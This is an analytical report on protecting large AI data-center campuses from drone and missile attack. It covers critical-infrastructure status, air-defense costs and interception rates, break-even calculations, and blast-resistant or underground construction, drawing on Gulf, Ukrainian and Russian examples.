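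Making data centers their own critical infrastructure sector would give them a lead agency, common security standards and rules for reporting attacks. It would not supply guards or let owners stop drones. Police don't need the change to act against drones, because the SAFER SKIES Act already covers critical infrastructure. A federal rule defines critical infrastructure as assets so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health. A gigawatt campus that runs government or hospital systems could already meet that definition. A campus that only trains a company's next model would have a weaker case, and formal recognition would help it most, for instance when its owner asked Homeland Security for a high-risk designation under Cotton's bill.

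The American Security Project estimates that closing the gaps in data centers' cyber and physical defenses would cost at least $2 billion by 2030. That would pay for guard forces as expensive as Savannah River's at five campuses for four years, with nothing left for cybersecurity or counter-drone equipment. The estimate is plausible if most sites need only better fences, cameras and software, but far too low if the government wants to guard every large AI data center like a nuclear weapons plant.

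## What air defense can stop and what it costs

Legal permission to stop a drone helps only if someone can find and hit it in time. Interceptors range from drones that cost a few thousand dollars to missiles that cost more than $30 million each. A system that works well against one threat may be useless against another.

### From detection to interception

Defenders have to detect an incoming weapon, track it, decide what to do and then stop it. A failure at any of these steps lets the weapon through.

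Radar usually gives the earliest warning. The Congressional Budget Office's July 2026 study, *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, puts radar's range against small drones at about six miles. Hills, trees and buildings shorten that range, and a small drone can look like a bird on radar. Radio-frequency detectors pick up the radio signals between a drone and its pilot from about 2.5 miles away. They can't detect a drone that follows a programmed route or is controlled through a fiber-optic cable, as some Russian and Ukrainian drones now are. Cameras have a range of about two miles in good light and less in fog.

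An attacker can also destroy the sensors. Iran hit early-warning radars in the Gulf at the start of the war, which made it easier for drones to get through, according to Andreas Krieg of King's College London, cited in Breaking Defense's *UAE fights off outsized share of Iranian attacks* (2026).

After detecting a weapon, defenders must track its position and course continuously so that they can aim. Small drones are hard to track because they can hover, turn sharply or drop behind a building. In C4ISRNET's *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026), a Ukrainian commander known as Phoenix says his crews need better radar more than anything else. They fly their interceptors by hand and have to see both the interceptor and its target.

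An operator must then judge whether the object is hostile, whether anyone may lawfully fire at it, and which weapon to use. Decoys make up about a third of Russia's mass drone attacks. Firing at every object wastes interceptors on decoys, but checking each one first takes time. A hobby drone flying at 40 miles an hour crosses the radar's six-mile range in nine minutes. The Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia also builds, flies at about 115 miles an hour and crosses it in about three minutes.

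The last step, stopping the drone, can fail too. Jammers work at one to two miles and take time to have an effect. Lasers must stay on the target for tens of seconds, and American forces have not yet deployed them widely. Missiles and bullets can miss. Wreckage from a drone that is shot down can still fall on the chillers, so defenders need to hit the drone well before it is above them.

### Four kinds of incoming weapon

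Small drones launched nearby are the cheapest threat, but defending against them takes a lot of equipment. CBO priced a full set for a base five miles square: four radars, 12 radio detectors with jammers, four interceptor launchers, 16 handheld jammers and a command system. It would cost $74 million to buy and install and $5 million a year to support. Adding Army soldiers to operate it around the clock would cost another $6.6 million a year. The equipment would need replacing every four or five years because drones change quickly.

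With the purchase spread over its service life, the total is $26 million to $30 million a year. That is about 0.3 percent of the reference campus's annual cost, or a little more than the cost of a one-day outage. The Abilene site covers about one-eighteenth of the area of CBO's base, so it would need fewer jammers. It would save less on radar, because warning time depends on the radar's range, not the size of the site. An owner could buy only the radio detectors and jammers for about $13 million, but they would not stop a drone that flies without a radio link.

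Long-range attack drones such as the Shahed carry much more explosive and often arrive in large groups. Ukraine counters them with interceptor drones, which cost $3,000 to $5,000 each and ram the target or explode beside it. By early 2026, interceptors accounted for a third of all aerial targets Ukraine destroyed, and in February they brought down more than 70 percent of the Shaheds destroyed over Kyiv. Jet-powered Shaheds can outrun the cheaper interceptors. Defenders can also use guns, helicopters and short-range missiles, though the missiles are expensive. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, puts the price of a missile for NASAMS, a common Western system, at slightly over $1 million.

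Cruise missiles are small jet aircraft that fly at roughly 500 miles an hour, often close to the ground. Because the Earth curves, a radar on a 50-foot tower cannot detect a missile flying at 100 feet until it is about 24 miles away, which leaves less than three minutes to respond. NASAMS and Patriot, the Army's main long-range air defense system, can both shoot down cruise missiles. The Army is also building IFPC, a system to protect fixed sites against cruise missiles and drones. IFPC currently fires a missile from the same family as the NASAMS round that CSIS priced.

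Ballistic missiles climb high on a rocket and then fall at several times the speed of sound. Very few systems can hit them. The Department of Defense's budget document *FY2027 Weapons* (2026) lists how many interceptors the Pentagon wants and what it expects to pay for them. Dividing the total cost by the quantity gives about $4.4 million for a PAC-3 MSE, Patriot's newest missile, and $13.3 million for a THAAD interceptor, which works at higher altitudes. The Navy's SM-3 costs $16 million or $31 million, depending on the version. A THAAD battery normally has 48 interceptors, which together cost about $640 million, excluding the battery's launchers, radar and crew.

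| Threat | Systems built for it | Price | What most often goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone launched nearby | Radar, jammers, small interceptors | $74 million per base, plus upkeep | Short warning; drones with no radio link |
| Long-range attack drone | Interceptor drones, guns, short-range missiles | $3,000 to $5,000 per interceptor drone; about $1 million per missile | Large numbers, decoys, jet engines |
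| Cruise missile | NASAMS, IFPC, Patriot | About $1 million to $4.4 million per missile | Low flight hides it from radar |
| Ballistic missile | Patriot, THAAD, SM-3 | $4.4 million to $31 million per missile | Speed; too few interceptors |

### How many weapons get through

A simple model shows why good defenses still let weapons through. Suppose an attacker sends N weapons and the defenders fire k shots at each. If each shot succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a weapon survives all k shots with probability (1 − p)^k. On average, N(1 − p)^k weapons get through, and the probability that none do is (1 − (1 − p)^k)^N.

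The table assumes that each shot has a 90 percent chance of success, which is high for a real weapon.

| Incoming weapons | Shots at each | Interceptors fired | Expected number that get through | Chance that none does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 2 | 12 percent |
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 0.2 | 82 percent |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 1 | 37 percent |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 0.1 | 90 percent |

If defenders fire one interceptor at each of 20 incoming weapons, they stop 90 percent of them on average, but at least one will probably still hit. Firing a second interceptor at each weapon greatly reduces that risk but takes twice as many interceptors. The attacker can undo much of that gain by sending more weapons.

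Defenders can save interceptors by firing one at each incoming weapon, checking the result and firing again only at the weapons they missed. Against 20 weapons, they would use about 22 interceptors on average, instead of the 40 needed to fire two at each from the start. This works only if there is time for a second shot, which is more likely against a slow drone than against a ballistic missile in its last seconds of flight.

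Real shots are not independent, because a single problem can make all of them fail. If the radar never detects a drone, a second interceptor won't help. If defenders fail to detect 5 percent of the weapons and fire two shots at each of the rest, the chance of stopping all 20 falls from 82 percent to 29 percent. Extra interceptors could not raise it above 36 percent, so better sensors would help more.

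A single failure can also let through every remaining weapon in a raid, for example if the radar breaks down, the software has a flaw or the launchers run out of interceptors. A site with a perfect interception rate over ten raids could therefore still lose everything in the eleventh.

### Reported rates in the Gulf and Ukraine

Nearly all combat interception rates come from governments at war, which have reasons to exaggerate them. The table gives the most detailed rates from 2026.

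| Defender and period | Weapons | Stopped | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, to March 2 | Drones | 645 of 689 | 94 percent |
| UAE, to March 8 | Drones | 1,342 of 1,422 | 94 percent |
| UAE, to March 8 | Cruise missiles | 8 of 8 | 100 percent |
| UAE, to March 10 | Ballistic missiles | 241 of 262 | 92 percent |
| Ukraine, October | Shahed-type drones | 4,859 of 6,473 | 75 percent |
| Ukraine, September to November | Ballistic and hypersonic missiles | 26 of about 331 | 8 percent |

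The Emirati figures come from the country's defense ministry. Arab Times' *UAE Intercept 161 Iranian Ballistic Missiles, 645 Drones* (2026) reproduces the ministry's count for March 2, the day after the first strike on Amazon. According to the ministry, 44 drones had come down on Emirati territory. Drones hit two Amazon facilities directly in those same few days. Iran had sent so many drones that an interception rate of 94 percent was not enough to protect the data centers. If 20 drones attacked one site and each had the same chance of getting through as the average drone in the first nine days, the defenders would stop all 20 only about 31 percent of the time.

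The interception rate for ballistic missiles depends on how you count those that fell into the sea. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, written for the defense publisher Janes, reports that two of the 262 missiles hit land and 19 fell in the sea. He gives the implied rate as 95 percent, but the other 241 missiles are 92 percent of the total. If the defenders ignored the missiles heading for the sea, they stopped 241 of the other 243, or 99 percent.

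After March 10 the ministry published only the number of weapons it had "engaged", a word that could include misses. It may have made the change to keep Iran from working out how many interceptors were left, as one analyst suggested to Breaking Defense. In *The UAE's First Sustained Air Defense Stress Test*, a Tel Aviv University analysis, Fainberg and Fadlon put interception rates for drones and ballistic missiles consistently above 95 percent up to the April 8 ceasefire. They warn that censorship makes the figures hard to verify. The ministry's own count for drones in early March gave a slightly lower rate.

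Later Gulf figures are even less useful. The top official of the Gulf Cooperation Council said in June that member states had intercepted more than 7,000 missiles and drones, according to Gulf Times' *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones* (2026), but we can't calculate an interception rate without the number launched. Attacks have continued since then, and Bahrain's military destroyed several more projectiles in mid-November, according to Vujanovic's *Bahrain intercepts Iranian attacks after first nationwide alert in months* (2026).

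Ukraine's interception rate has changed quickly. The share of aerial targets it stopped rose from 80.2 percent in December 2025 to 90 percent in March 2026 (Kossov, 2026, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*). Russia then sent more jet-powered Shaheds. In October, Ukraine stopped 89 percent of conventional Shaheds but only 66 percent of the jets (Armed Forces of Ukraine, 2026, *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October*). The overall rate of 75 percent implies that about three in five were jets. By late November, the rate against jets had risen to 77 percent in one week, although 255 still got through (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*).

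*Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) lists dozens of large cruise missiles and 143 of a small type called the Banderol among the targets intercepted. It again does not give the number Russia launched.

Ukraine intercepts a far smaller share of ballistic missiles than the Emirates, although both countries use Patriot. The figure of 331 launches is an outside research group's estimate, but even a large error would leave Ukraine's rate very low. The main reason appears to be a shortage of interceptors. NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the Pentagon was delaying about 60 Patriot interceptors and that some launchers were empty. President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine was receiving only 12 a month. Russian missiles may also be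 harder to hit than Iranian ones.

These national rates don't predict what would happen at one campus. Defenders put their best equipment around the places they value most, so a well-defended site should do better than average and a neglected one worse. Some drones that got past the defenses also landed in fields.

### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop one weapon divided by what that weapon cost the attacker. A ratio above one means the defender is spending more than the attacker.

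A Shahed drone costs Russia as little as $35,000, according to a CSIS estimate cited by C4ISRNET. A single Patriot missile used to stop one costs $4.4 million, a ratio of about 125 to 1, and firing two missiles doubles it. C4ISRNET puts the ratio at 85 to 1 because it uses an older missile price of about $3 million. The drone's price is also uncertain. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Started 2026 With Record Anti-Shahed Drone Production* reports that a Shahed can cost upwards of $100,000, which would lower the ratio to 44 to 1 for one missile.

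Interceptor drones shift the cost advantage to the defender. At $4,000 each and a 60 percent success rate, which Zelensky has said they exceed on average, they cost about $6,700 for each Shahed destroyed, a defender-to-attacker cost ratio of about 0.2 to 1. Zelensky has also given a figure of about $10,000 per Shahed destroyed, according to RazomUA's *Ukraine 400 Times More Effective at Intercepting "Shaheds"*, which would make the ratio about 0.3 to 1.

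The February results suggest a higher cost. Ukrainian crews flew about 6,300 interceptor sorties that month and destroyed just over 1,500 Russian drones of various types, or about one for every four flights. The 60 percent rate may count only the flights that reached a target. If every interceptor was lost and cost $5,000, Ukraine spent about $21,000 on each drone it destroyed, not counting radars and crews. That is still only 0.6 times what the drone cost Russia.

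The ratio of the defender's spending to the attacker's is a poor guide to whether the owner of a $50 billion campus should fire. If the campus has seven buildings, each is worth about $7 billion with its share of the equipment, so a $4.4 million missile that saves one is well worth its price. The ratio matters more in a long war, where the side that spends more on each exchange may run out first.

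Missile supply limits air defense more than money does. The Pentagon's fiscal 2026 budget paid for 357 PAC-3 MSE interceptors. Iran had launched 314 ballistic missiles at the Emirates alone by March 17, according to the Emirati ministry, and firing two interceptors at each would have used 628. The Pentagon wants 3,203 for fiscal 2027, but more than 90 percent depend on a separate spending law. Lockheed Martin, which makes the interceptor, introduced a simpler version in July at less than half the price, according to the company's *PAC-3*. Until production catches up, a private campus would compete for Patriot missiles with cities, military bases and allies.

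Attackers can also afford to lose most of their drones. CSIS estimates that Russia spends about $350,000 on Shaheds for each target it hits, counting the drones that fail. A successful attack on a data center could cost its owner many times that.

### Air defense at individual data centers

The United Arab Emirates is adding air defense to its planned five-gigawatt AI campus, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times. Three unnamed sources told Reuters that the new plans include drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming equipment. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said only that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review. Reuters could not determine what the changes would cost.

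Private companies are also trying to sell air defense to data center owners. ServerNews' *Impact Drones готовит автономные дроны-перехватчики для защиты ЦОД* (2026) describes a San Francisco start-up that plans to station autonomous interceptor drones in sealed containers at data centers and power sites. One model is a quadcopter for slow, low targets, and the other has a jet engine for fast ones. The company hoped to start trial deliveries in the third quarter of 2026. An American data center owner would need new authority from Congress to use the interceptors legally.

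Even where the law lets companies defend their own data centers, they will probably be able to defend them only against drones. Alexei Lukatsky, a consultant at the Russian security company Positive Technologies, told the state news site Vesti in October 2026 that data centers were unlikely to get their own protection against missiles but might acquire jammers and anti-drone guns. Russia had only just begun to let private companies buy such equipment, and he said the companies had no staff who knew how to use it.

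### Which threats could reach an American campus

An attacker who smuggled drones into the United States would not need long-range ones. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases with small drones hidden in trucks. The trucks carried wooden cabins whose roofs opened by remote control near the bases to release the drones. One target, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine. Ukraine said it used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and 10 destroyed.

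Neither distance from the front nor fences and guards protected these bases. The drones flew for only a few minutes, so defenses set up to detect bombers and missiles from abroad had little chance to respond. The operators reportedly controlled some of the drones through Russia's mobile phone network, which defenders cannot jam without also cutting off other people's phones.

Roughly 30 drones attacked each of the four bases that Ukraine reached. If 30 attacked the reference campus and the defenders had one shot at each, with a 90 percent chance of stopping it, three would get through on average. The chance of stopping all 30 would be 4 percent. CBO cautions that a large enough attack could overwhelm even its $74 million set of equipment.

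A campus in Texas is therefore more exposed to small drones than to any other threat from the air. But the June 2025 operation took a state intelligence service about a year and a half to prepare. A lone attacker could more easily launch one or two drones, which a working defense would have a good chance of stopping.

The other threats depend on a war with a major power. A ship off the coast could launch long-range drones or cruise missiles, and a submarine could launch cruise missiles without being seen first. CBO's *National Cruise Missile Defense* says American defenses against long-range ballistic missiles are "ill-suited" to cruise missiles because they look for warheads high above the atmosphere. Russia and China could reach any American site with intercontinental ballistic missiles, but these normally carry nuclear warheads, and losing a data center would be minor compared with the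 other damage from a nuclear war.

### What Golden Dome would cover

Golden Dome is President Trump's plan for a national missile defense system, which he wants in operation by 2028, according to The Washington Times (2026). The Pentagon requested $17.9 billion for it in fiscal 2027. Much of the design is secret, so the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) based its estimate of $1.2 trillion over 20 years on a system that would meet the goals in Trump's order. The program's head, General Michael Guetlein, expects Golden Dome to cost $185 billion, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026).

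Most of the money in CBO's version of Golden Dome would go to 7,800 interceptor satellites, enough to engage ten intercontinental missiles launched at almost the same time. Ground sites would fire at the warheads that got past the satellites. The part most relevant to a data center is a regional layer of 35 sites with Patriot, THAAD and SM-6 missiles (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*). These sites could shoot down both cruise and ballistic missiles.

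Thirty-five sites are fewer than one per state, and ground radar can detect a low-flying cruise missile only at short range. A campus near a site might be well protected, but one 200 miles away would get very little protection against cruise missiles. None of the ground layers is designed to stop small drones launched nearby, which are the most likely threat from the air.

CBO also doubts that such a system could stop a major attack. Defence Industry Europe's *Golden Dome missile defense system could cost $1.2 trillion* quotes CBO as saying the system "would not be an impenetrable shield". The system might deter or defeat a small raid by Russia or China, but it might also lead them to plan larger ones. In the leakage model, they would raise N until some weapons got through. The owner of the reference campus should treat Golden Dome as possible extra protection in a war with a major power,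 and plan for drones separately.

### When protection pays for itself

A defensive measure breaks even for the owner when the yearly chance of an attack equals the measure's annual cost divided by the losses it would prevent in an attack.

Suppose that an attack on the reference campus would cost $5 billion. That is a tenth of the campus's price and close to the $4.6 billion estimated earlier for an outage as long as the one in Amazon's first Emirati zone. A measure that halves the loss would save $2.5 billion in an attack. If the measure costs $100 million a year, it saves more than it costs, on average, when the yearly chance of attack is above 4 percent ($100 million divided by $2.5 billion).

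| Annual cost | Loss in an attack | Share of loss prevented | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $28 million | $5 billion | Half | 1.1 percent |
| $100 million | $5 billion | Half | 4 percent |
| $100 million | $5 billion | A tenth | 20 percent |
| $100 million | $50 billion | Half | 0.4 percent |

The $28 million in the top row is the approximate annual cost of CBO's full set of counter-drone equipment and the soldiers to run it. Assuming the equipment halves the damage from an attack, it would be worth buying if serious drone attacks on the campus were expected more often than about once every 90 years.

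A 4 percent annual chance of attack is high for an American site in peacetime. If 100 large campuses each faced that risk, there would be about four attacks a year, each costing billions of dollars. All the well-documented strikes of 2026 were in countries at war or within range of one. A 1 percent chance is more plausible, though nobody has enough data to estimate it well.

The test is only as reliable as its figures for the loss and the share prevented, and both are guesses. The chance of attack should also include only attacks the measure can stop. Jammers can't stop a ballistic missile or a login with a stolen password, so the owner should leave those risks out when deciding whether to buy jammers.

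The calculation leaves out losses to anyone but the owner. Customers may lose data, and the government may lose computing power it needs in a war, so a measure that costs the owner more than it saves could still be worth public money. It also leaves out the harm a defense can do to neighbors and aircraft.

The test also treats the chance of attack as fixed, but a visible defense might persuade an attacker to give up, choose another campus or send more drones. It compares each measure with doing nothing, although the owner could spend the same $100 million on stronger walls, spare transformers or a second site.

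## Blast-resistant and underground construction

Air defenses let some weapons through, so an owner also has to limit the damage from those that land. Passive defenses range from nets over the chillers to data halls cut deep into rock, and each protects against a particular class of weapon. Even the deepest hall needs cooling equipment at the surface.

### How explosions damage a building

A weapon that explodes near a building throws out fragments and a wave of high pressure, called the blast. *Planning Positions*, a chapter of the US Army's 1985 manual on field fortifications, explains that the fragments from a near miss arrive before the blast and can crack bare concrete so badly that the blast destroys it. The chapter advises covering concrete with sandbags or 15 inches of soil. Even if a wall holds, chunks can fly off its inner face, and in a data hall they could break racks and coolant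 pipes.

Roofs are harder to design. Lightweight beams can carry enough earth to stop fragments from an explosion overhead, but a roof must be much stronger to survive a shell exploding on it. A weapon with a delayed fuze is the greatest threat to a covered structure because it can break through the roof before it explodes.

Public guidance is not detailed enough to tell a designer how thick to make a structure. The detailed manual, DoD's *Design and Analysis of Hardened Structures to Conventional Weapons Effects* (2002), is available only to government agencies, their contractors and some allies. The *DoD Security Engineering Facilities Planning Manual* (2008) is public. Planners use it to choose the attack and the level of protection to design for, and then to look up the added cost. Its list of attack methods covers vehicle bombs, gunfire and break-ins, but not drones.

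Ukraine provides better evidence, because it has spent years protecting large outdoor electrical equipment from Russian attack. It defined three levels of protection in 2023, according to *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system* (2025), an investigation by the news site Censor.net. The table lists them with the other measures, roughly in order of cost. The dollar figures assume 41 hryvnias to the dollar.

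| Measure | Meant to withstand | Ukrainian equivalent and price |
|---|---|---|
| Screens and nets | Small drones | No reliable price |
| Walls of sandbags or stone | Fragments | Level I; no reliable price |
| Spacing and spares | Loss of one building or machine | No reliable price |
| Reinforced concrete shelters and roofs | Direct hits by attack drones; missile fragments | Level II; $3 million to $12 million per transformer |
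| Shallow burial under layered concrete | Direct hits by individual missiles | Level III; about $109 million per substation |
| Deep rock | Large penetrating bombs | None |

### Nets, walls and spacing

Nets and screens are the quickest measures to install, and they need no special legal authority. JIATF 401's *Physical Protection of Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a guide from the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, recommends nets or tensioned cables above power equipment. It also suggests blocking the view from the air, and includes a photograph of tents hiding a data center's backup generators. Tents can make it harder for a pilot to pick out critical equipment, though they cannot hide a gigawatt campus.

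Nets also let air through, so they are one of the few protections that can go directly over a chiller. The guide claims only that such obstacles can deter cheap consumer drones. A Shahed weighs about 200 kilograms and would tear through light netting, and a drone that explodes on the net can still spray fragments into the equipment below. In a leaked document described by Antoniuk, the Russian oil company Rosneft conceded that many such defenses could not guarantee safety from explosions or debris.

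Walls protect against fragments. Ukraine's Level I protection consists of large sandbags and gabions, which are wire cages filled with stones. Walls around a chiller have to stand far enough back for air to flow in. If they are too close, the chiller draws in its own hot exhaust and cools less.

Spacing keeps one explosion from damaging two buildings. American explosives-safety rules use the formula D = 40 × W^(1/3), where W is the weight of explosive in pounds and D is the distance in feet at which blast should do only limited damage to an ordinary building. For a Shahed with a 110-pound warhead, D is about 190 feet. For a cruise missile with 1,000 pounds of explosive, it is 400 feet, so nine times the explosive requires only about twice the distance. Fragments can fly farther than these distances.

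The reference campus could be built with this much space between buildings. Crusoe, the company building the Abilene campus, puts the total floor area of its eight buildings there at about 4 million square feet for 1.2 gigawatts, or roughly 500,000 square feet each. Seven single-story buildings of that size, spaced 400 feet apart, would fit on about 200 acres. However, the spacing would not protect a substation or cooling plant that all seven share.

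Spare machines do not prevent damage, but they shorten the outage. Copies of data at a distant site do the same for customers. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, says in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) that the cheapest way to protect cloud customers' data is to duplicate it in another region. Duplicating a gigawatt of computing, however, would cost another $50 billion.

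### Concrete shelters and roofs

Ukraine's Level II shelters, which are reinforced concrete structures around individual transformers, have performed well. By October 2025, the grid operator Ukrenergo and the state Restoration Agency had moved 69 large transformers into shelters and connected them. A parliamentary commission found only one case in which a missile broke through a shelter and destroyed the transformer inside, according to *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system*. Russia destroyed several other transformers at sites where the shelters were unfinished. *Second-level protection has proven its effectiveness at energy facilities*, published by Ukrinform, reports Energy Minister Denys Shmyhal's claim that some shelters had survived up to 20 drone hits.

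Shmyhal was defending his government's program. The commission's favorable verdict on the shelters carries more weight because the commission was more independent and also found that the Restoration Agency had paid three to four times the market price. Nobody has published how many of the 69 Russia hit.

The minister also argued that a shelter costs less than one Patriot missile, which he priced at $3 million. This is true of Ukrenergo's shelters, which cost an average of up to 120 million hryvnias ($2.9 million) to protect each transformer, but not of the Restoration Agency's, which cost 200 million to 500 million hryvnias (about $5 million to $12 million). Even the more expensive shelters may be a better buy than a missile, because they can survive repeated attacks and a missile can be used only once.

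If the reference campus had 20 large transformers, shelters at these prices would cost $60 million to $240 million, at most half a percent of the campus's cost. American construction costs more, but the total would probably stay small. Transformers are suited to enclosed shelters because they turn only about 1 percent of the power passing through them into heat. A chiller needs open air and would stop working in a closed concrete box.

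A data hall can have a concrete roof if the chillers move off it. The reference campus would need roughly 3.3 million square feet of floor at Abilene's ratio. Covering that area with a meter of reinforced concrete would take about 310,000 cubic meters and cost $300 million to $600 million at $1,000 to $2,000 a cubic meter. The roof would weigh about 2.4 tonnes per square meter, so the walls, columns and foundations would cost more too. Whether a meter is enough depends on the weapon and on calculations in the restricted manual.

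Few owners build this way. John Bekisz of the security consultancy Guidepost told Jones that protection against missiles had "not been the top priority". Data centers were adding blast-proof windows, strong doors and vehicle barriers, mostly to protect against car bombs and smuggled explosives.

### Burial near the surface

Ukraine tried to protect substations from direct missile hits but largely gave up. Its Level III design called for underground structures of 10,000 square meters with many layers of concrete, according to UNN's *Russia strikes the same targets with Shaheds up to 20 times*. The Restoration Agency signed 22 contracts worth a total of 98.3 billion hryvnias, an average of $109 million each. Most of the work stopped in 2024 because foreign donors would not pay for an untested design, and by October 2025 the agency had not finished any of the structures.

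Oleksandr Kharchenko, who directs Ukraine's Energy Research Center, thinks stopping was right. He says in Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukraine’s energy vulnerability* that protecting one substation this way costs three or four times as much as the equipment inside, and he would rather have Ukraine stock spares. Comparing the cost of protection with the value of the equipment makes burial look better for the reference campus's data halls, where $34 billion of servers and networking cost far more than the buildings around them. By Kharchenko's reasoning, an owner should stock spare transformers and bury only the chips.

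Ukraine has since returned to burial on a smaller scale. *Ukraine starts burying power substations ahead of a fourth winter of strikes* (Aris, 2026) reports that Ukrenergo moved its first substation underground in 2026 and was working on a second, at tens of millions of dollars each. Nobody there is trying to bury a whole power station. Serhii Sukhomlyn, head of the Restoration Agency, said that covering a large thermal plant would take about five years and require a structure like the one over the Chornobyl reactor. He called this "absolutely unrealistic" and proposed protecting only individual parts.

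### Why the cooling plant stays at the surface

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the reference campus produces a gigawatt of heat at full power. That heat has to leave the site because the rock around an underground hall cannot absorb it fast enough. If the temperature in the rock fell by 1°C with every meter of distance from the hall, about 3 watts would flow through each square meter of wall, and absorbing a gigawatt would take more than 300 square kilometers of wall.

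One way to remove the heat is to evaporate water, which takes about 2.4 million joules per kilogram. A gigawatt is a billion joules a second:

- 1,000,000,000 ÷ 2,400,000 ≈ 417 kilograms of water a second
- 417 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 36 million kilograms, or 36,000 tonnes, a day

That is about 9.5 million gallons a day. Cooling towers also drain some water to flush out salts, so the campus would have to draw more than it evaporates.

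The alternative is to blow air past the equipment. A cubic meter of air weighs about 1.2 kilograms, and each kilogram absorbs about 1,005 joules for every degree it warms. If the air warms by 10°C:

- 1.2 × 1,005 × 10 ≈ 12,060 joules per cubic meter
- 1,000,000,000 ÷ 12,060 ≈ 83,000 cubic meters of air a second

Moving that much air at 10 meters a second, the speed of a strong breeze, requires an exhaust opening of 8,300 square meters, or about one and a half American football fields, and an intake of similar size. Letting the air warm by 20°C would halve both, but each would still leave a hole of about 4,150 square meters in the bunker's roof.

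Water pipes are a much better way to get heat out of a buried hall. If the water warms by 10°C, 24 cubic meters a second can carry away a gigawatt. At 3 meters a second, that flow would fit in about ten pipes a meter wide, with another ten for the return. So the chips can sit deep underground as long as pipes connect them to cooling towers or dry coolers on the surface.

Some underground data centers send their heat into a body of water instead. Lefdal Mine Datacenter, in a former mineral mine on Norway's west coast, draws cold water from a fjord. This avoids the need for cooling towers, but the data center then depends on its water intake and pumps, and few inland American sites have 24 cubic meters of cold water per second available.

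An owner could store cold water underground for use after an attack. If the water could warm by 30°C, absorbing the campus's heat would take about 29,000 tonnes of it an hour, enough to fill eleven and a half Olympic swimming pools. A full day would take 275 pools of water. An hour's supply would give operators time to save work and shut down in an orderly way, or it could cool a tenth of the campus for ten hours.

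An underground data center needs other connections to the surface too. Power cables have to come in from outside, unless the generators are also underground, in which case they need air, fuel and an exhaust. Fiber-optic cables must connect the campus to its users. Staff need fresh air, and the tunnels must be wide enough to bring in new racks. Ukrainian engineers appear to have reached the same conclusion about heat. According to Sheremet, in *Concrete blocks and sandbags*, they moved underground the parts of energy facilities that do not need ventilation.

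Burial therefore protects the chips far better than it keeps them running. An attacker who destroyed its cooling towers would stop a buried campus as surely as an ordinary one. But the owner would keep the $34 billion of machines, which could take years to replace, and would need to replace only cooling equipment, which might take weeks with spares on hand. An owner worried about interruption might gain more from many small cooling plants spread around the site than from a deeper hall.

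### The Emirati plan

The United Arab Emirates is reconsidering the layout of its five-gigawatt AI campus as well as its air defenses. The original plan put everything on ten square miles in Abu Dhabi. The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that the project will now probably become a network of data centers across the country, according to four people familiar with it who spoke to Reuters. Officials were considering putting some of the network underground, and facilities with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. Most of the country is flat desert, so the mountain sites would have to be in the north and northeast.

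The $30 billion first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, will probably go ahead at its current site, with some changes to protect it from air attack. One source also expected blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. The backup cooling may matter more than the concrete, because the heat has to leave the building.

Reuters could not determine how close the authorities were to a final plan or how long the changes would delay it. Warner (2026) reports in *UAE infrastructure moves underground* that Dubai may also put parts of its new airport underground.

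Spreading the campus out would force an enemy to attack more targets, but defenders would have more to protect. It would also make training one model on all five gigawatts harder, because the chips would have to exchange data over long distances.

### The Russian plans

Russia has gone further on paper. In late August 2026 President Vladimir Putin signed a decree that lets the government temporarily take over critical infrastructure if its operators fail to protect it, according to Antoniuk. The digital ministry's recommendations followed in October, after the strikes on Yandex. They divide critical data centers into three categories, which SecurityLab's *Серверы уходят в бункеры* (2026) sets out:

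| Category | Effect of losing the site | Recommended building |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Disrupts key state functions for an hour or more | Preferably underground, in rock or in a bunker |
| K2 | Disrupts important regional or industry systems for four hours or more | Permanent building above ground |
| K3 | Serious losses for individual organizations only | Ordinary building |

The Insider reports that the bunker recommendation applies to strategic sites that are not yet finished. Existing data centers should add nets, sensors, jammers and barriers, and have structures that protect the halls, cooling and power from fragments and blast. The ministry has not said publicly which parts will be compulsory or when. Some experts expect the shelters, nets, sensors and duplicate connections to add 5 to 10 percent to the cost of building a site. That would be $0.8 billion to $1.6 billion for the reference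 campus if the percentage applied to everything except the servers.

Under these categories, a campus that only trained a company's next model would probably be K3. The ministry ranks sites by what the state would lose during an outage, so a $50 billion campus could get a lower category than a small government server room.

Rostelecom, Russia's state-controlled telecommunications company, is working on underground data centers and has discussed building one with the mining company Nornickel, Vedomosti reported on November 2. Rostelecom plans to offer customers three kinds of protection: a backup site with copies of their data, computing spread over several distant sites, or a buried data center for the most serious threats. Nornickel has mines and infrastructure in cold regions, where the climate would help with cooling. Another proposal would use worked-out open-pit coal mines, according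 to BFM.

According to Kommersant, the digital ministry said in mid-November that by the end of the year it would draw up support for building data centers in the regions, including cheap loans. None of these announcements includes an opening date for a new underground site.

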